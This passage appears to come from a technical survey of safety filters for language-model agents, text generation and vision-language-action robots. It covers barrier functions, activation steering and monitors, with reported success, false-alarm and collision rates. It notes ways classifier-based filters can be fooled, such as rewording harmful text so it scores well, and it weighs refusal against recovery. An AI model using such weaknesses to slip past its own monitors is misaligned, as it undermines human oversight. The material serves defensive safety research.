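Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard only once, but it gave the highest success rate when it protected three agents of different sizes. They compared it with a guardrail that halts the simulation when it predicts that the next step will end in failure, although a real car at the same speed would keep moving. This guardrail had the fewest failures, but the agents reached the goal no more often with it than without it.

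Adding a recovery policy to this guardrail hardly helped, because the guardrail looks only one step ahead. Suppose an obstacle with a radius of 10 m lies straight ahead. The car's turning radius is 12 m, so it must start to turn at least 8.4 m before the obstacle. It travels 5 m in one step, so a monitor that predicts only one step raises the alarm too late to avoid the crash.

In the shopping test, the agent starts with a cart of up to ten items and must bring the total under $50 by removing at most five. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts. The small model that ReGuard was trained from succeeded with five carts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

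In the third test, the ReGuard filter gives advice in plain sentences to another language model, which drives the car. In one version, the driver does the opposite of any advice that does not sound urgent.

| Driver | Reached the goal, alone → with ReGuard | Failed, alone → with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% → 64.2% | 54.7% → 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% → 41.6% | 67.8% → 57.1% | 72.4% |

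ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering choice, which came from the policy with access to the simulator's state. The test therefore shows that ReGuard can phrase advice so that the driver follows it, but not that it can work out the right advice.

### Filtering text as the model writes it

An early filter for text, by Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, checks each token before the program appends it. Let $x$ be the text so far and $h(x)$ a classifier's score, which is non-negative for acceptable texts. The filter allows a token $t$ only if

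$$h(x+t)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(x),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

where $x+t$ is the text with the token added. This is the discrete-time barrier condition. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to one.

Miyaoka and Inoue used a filter based on a control barrier function to keep the tone of a Llama 3 model positive. Their score is the classifier's probability for "positive" minus the larger of the probabilities for "neutral" and "negative". A text rated 70% positive, 20% neutral and 10% negative has a score of 0.5. With $\alpha=0.3$, the next token must keep the score at 0.35 or more. With $\alpha=0.8$ the limit is 0.1, and with $\alpha=1$ the filter blocks only tokens that make the score negative. They report that the barrier condition achieved the desired tone with fewer interventions. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large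 Language Models* (2025), they stress that the filter is an add-on that requires no retraining of the language model.

The filter keeps the score non-negative only if every acceptable text has at least one allowed next token, and a sentiment classifier does not ensure this. The classifier also has to rate unfinished sentences. "The film was not" may look negative, but it could continue with "just good but brilliant".

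In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) train a network to predict, from the language model's activations, the lowest margin the text will reach if the filter does not intervene. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the label "offensive". If the predicted margin falls to a threshold, the filter samples small changes to the activations and applies the one with the highest predicted margin.

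A negative value here means that the language model would fail without intervention, whereas in ordinary reachability analysis it means that no policy can prevent failure. This resembles the certificate that So and colleagues built from a known policy, with the language model itself as the policy. Intervening after a warning may therefore still prevent the offensive text, and warnings came on average 7 to 10 tokens before it.

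The table covers only prompts that led to an offensive answer without a filter, and gives the share whose answers became inoffensive with one. SaP and RE-Control are earlier methods that also change activations.

| Language model | SaP | RE-Control | Latent reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19.0% | 48.4% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 69.4% |
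| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 67.4% |

The same classifier defined failure during training and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from texts that score well without being better. The filter also raises many false alarms. For Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98% of offensive answers and 25% of harmless ones. Between 4 and 14% of this model's answers were offensive, depending on the dataset, so 61 to 86% of the alarms would be false.

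*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the quadratic program to activations. It treats the change in activations from one token to the next as the command, and computes the smallest adjustment that satisfies a set of learned barriers. A smooth approximation merges several barriers into one, so the filter can compute the adjustment with a formula instead of a solver. In tests with four model families and ten kinds of attack, the filter substantially reduced the number of successful attacks, and each correction was 58 to 79 times faster than with SaP.

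In the filter's simple model of the dynamics, the activations move wherever the filter sends them. This model is accurate for the current token, because the filter overwrites the activations, but it does not predict what the network will compute next. The filter also acts only after the activations have crossed the learned boundary, so it corrects violations instead of preventing them. Tran and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the barriers capture the intended notion of safety. The training labels reflect that notion only coarsely, because every token of an unsafe answer is labeled unsafe, including a harmless opening word.

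Other researchers have worked on the mathematics of staying inside the boundary. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* uses a continuous-time model of a language model and proves that controlling only the first token turns any function that meets mild conditions into a control barrier function. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) present a filter that also keeps a set distance from the boundary if the network and the classifier meet certain conditions. They tested it on a small simulated model. Such proofs do not show that the boundary separates toxic texts from harmless ones.

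### What is the smallest change to a text?

For a car, braking at 2 m/s² is closer to coasting than braking at 5 m/s² is, but there is no agreed measure of how close two texts are. Deleting "not" from "do not take these tablets together" reverses the advice, while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning intact.

Pass-through is easy to apply to text because it only requires leaving acceptable outputs unchanged. Designers can also count overrides. Kumar and colleagues measure lost usefulness as the average drop in a task score from the original output to the filtered one. This measure corresponds to the smallest loss of task value and doesn't require a distance between texts, but someone has to supply the score.

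Filters that choose tokens can compare probabilities instead of texts. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for the next token and $A$ the set of allowed tokens. A common measure of how far new probabilities $Q$ depart from $P$ is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ under $Q$. The closest $Q$ to $P$ that uses only allowed tokens scales up the probabilities of those tokens by the same factor, so that they sum to 1. Its divergence from $P$ is $-\ln P(A)$, which is 0.1 if the allowed tokens had a total probability of 90% and 1.6 if they had 20%. Miyaoka and Inoue use this correction, with a shortcut that considers only the most likely tokens.

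But making the smallest change to each token can change the whole text more than necessary. Suppose a model starts 90% of its answers with "Sure" and 10% with "First". Both words are harmless, but only 10% of the answers that start with "Sure" end safely, compared with 90% of those that start with "First". A filter that checks one token at a time leaves the 90:10 split unchanged and has to intervene later. The closest safe distribution over complete answers is the model's own distribution restricted to safe answers. Its split is 50:50, because safe answers that start with "Sure" and safe answers that start with "First" each make up 9% of the model's original answers.

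*RBCBF* deals with late intervention by going back to an earlier point in the text. It treats a harmful answer as the result of risk that built up over many tokens, selects where to intervene and corrects the probabilities there. This is possible as long as nobody has read the text, but a car cannot return to the point where it should have braked.

Distances between activations are easy to compute, but nobody has shown that equal distances correspond to equal changes in meaning. Karnik and Bansal call their correction minimal, but their filter picks the change with the highest predicted safety within a fixed radius, not the smallest sufficient one. In one of their examples, the prompt begins a question about the reader's feelings, and the unfiltered model continues with a violent scenario. With the filter, the question becomes how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm",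 which is inoffensive but makes no sense.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A robot arm has positions, speeds and distances, so the geometric methods apply directly. The difficulty is specifying what the arm must avoid. If the instruction is to pick up a bowl, the filter must let the arm touch the bowl but not the milk carton next to it.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which names the obstacle most likely to be in the way. Another network finds the object in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. The system encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and uses the distance between them as the certificate. A quadratic program with one constraint then corrects the VLA's movements in about 0.36 milliseconds.

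Hu and colleagues tested it on 1,600 simulated runs in which an obstacle stood near the target or in the robot's path. The nominal controller was π0.5, the VLA that Huang and colleagues also used. The table gives the results when the filter could change both position and orientation. A task counts as completed even if the robot hit something on the way.

| Task group | No collision, unfiltered | No collision, filtered | Completed, unfiltered | Completed, filtered |
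|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter improved completion in three groups of tasks, partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. It lowered completion in the group of long tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that corrections can take the arm to heights that are rare in the training data, where the VLA behaves erratically. Huang and colleagues' varied demonstrations address this problem.

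A theorem in the paper guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet 31% of the filtered runs had a collision. The theorem assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose both objects. But the program discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre as likely errors, so the ellipsoid can be too small. The certificate also does not cover the rest of the arm.

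The filter in *VLPSA* (2026) protects the robot's whole body. It allowed a third as many collisions as a variant of Hu and colleagues' filter, and a similar share of runs were both safe and successful. Some failures occurred when the VLA tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) warns of similar deadlocks.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the VLA's own attention, the weight the network gives to each part of the image, to tell the target from the obstacles. This removes the need for a separate vision-language model, but the filter needs access to the network's internals and can share its mistakes.

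A filter trained on images can take its constraint as a written instruction. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), such filters reduced collisions, but when they worked from images and text, the robot still collided in 46 to 72% of runs on two tasks. Interpreting language also takes time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes systems that combine a geometric filter in the fast control loop with a language-based monitor that runs about once a second. A robot that receives 20 commands a second would carry out about 20 of them between the monitor's checks.

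### Harm without a margin

Some premises of the safety theorem hold better for text than for cars. The filter can predict exactly what happens when it appends a token, it has no sensor errors, and it can check every token before anyone reads it. The failure set is the weak point. A shopping budget has a natural margin in dollars, but a classifier's score measures how strongly a text resembles its training examples of harm, so rewording a harmful answer can improve the score without making the answer less harmful. Some harm also depends on how a reader combines several answers that each look harmless.

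When an agent's messages affect people, those people become part of the dynamics. In Pandya and colleagues' advice test, the driver was a language model with fixed instructions, so ReGuard could learn how it reacts. With real drivers, the theorem requires a bound on how they react, and a bound wide enough to cover every reaction would leave hardly any advice that counts as safe.

The filter's input may also leave out what the decision depends on. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, study a controller that chooses whether a language model should help, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller sees the governing policy and two on/off features extracted from the model's activations. In one example, two requests produce the same features under the same policy. One involves arranging an accessible meeting, and the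 other involves fabricated documents. Human raters' scores gave these losses, where lower is better:

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible meeting | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

With full information, the controller would help with the meeting and refuse the documents, for an average loss of 0.05. Since it cannot tell the requests apart, its best option is to refuse both, for an average loss of 0.3125. Training the controller more cannot fix this, just as it could not when wet and dry roads produced the same latent state.

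Li and Shen picked this pair after looking at the data. Across 96 cases from policy areas not used for fitting, the average extra loss was 0.117 with one feature extractor and 0.108 with another. In a sample that included areas used for fitting, the average was about 0.035. These figures probably overstate the problem for practical filters, which can use thousands of activations instead of two features. The comparison also uses the best-rated response in each case, so errors in the ratings make full information look more valuable than it is.

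Refusing the meeting request has a drawback, but it leads to no further harm. Refusal is also a much simpler fallback to verify than a learned recovery policy. However, refusing can cause further harm when an agent is halfway through a task. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old insurance and a guardrail then blocks the purchase of the new one, the customer is left uninsured. A recovery policy might find another insurer, or it might buy the wrong cover.

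A filter that plans ahead could avoid this choice by using the states where the agent can safely stop as its terminal safe set. It would reject the cancellation until the new insurance is in force, so the agent could safely stop at every step.
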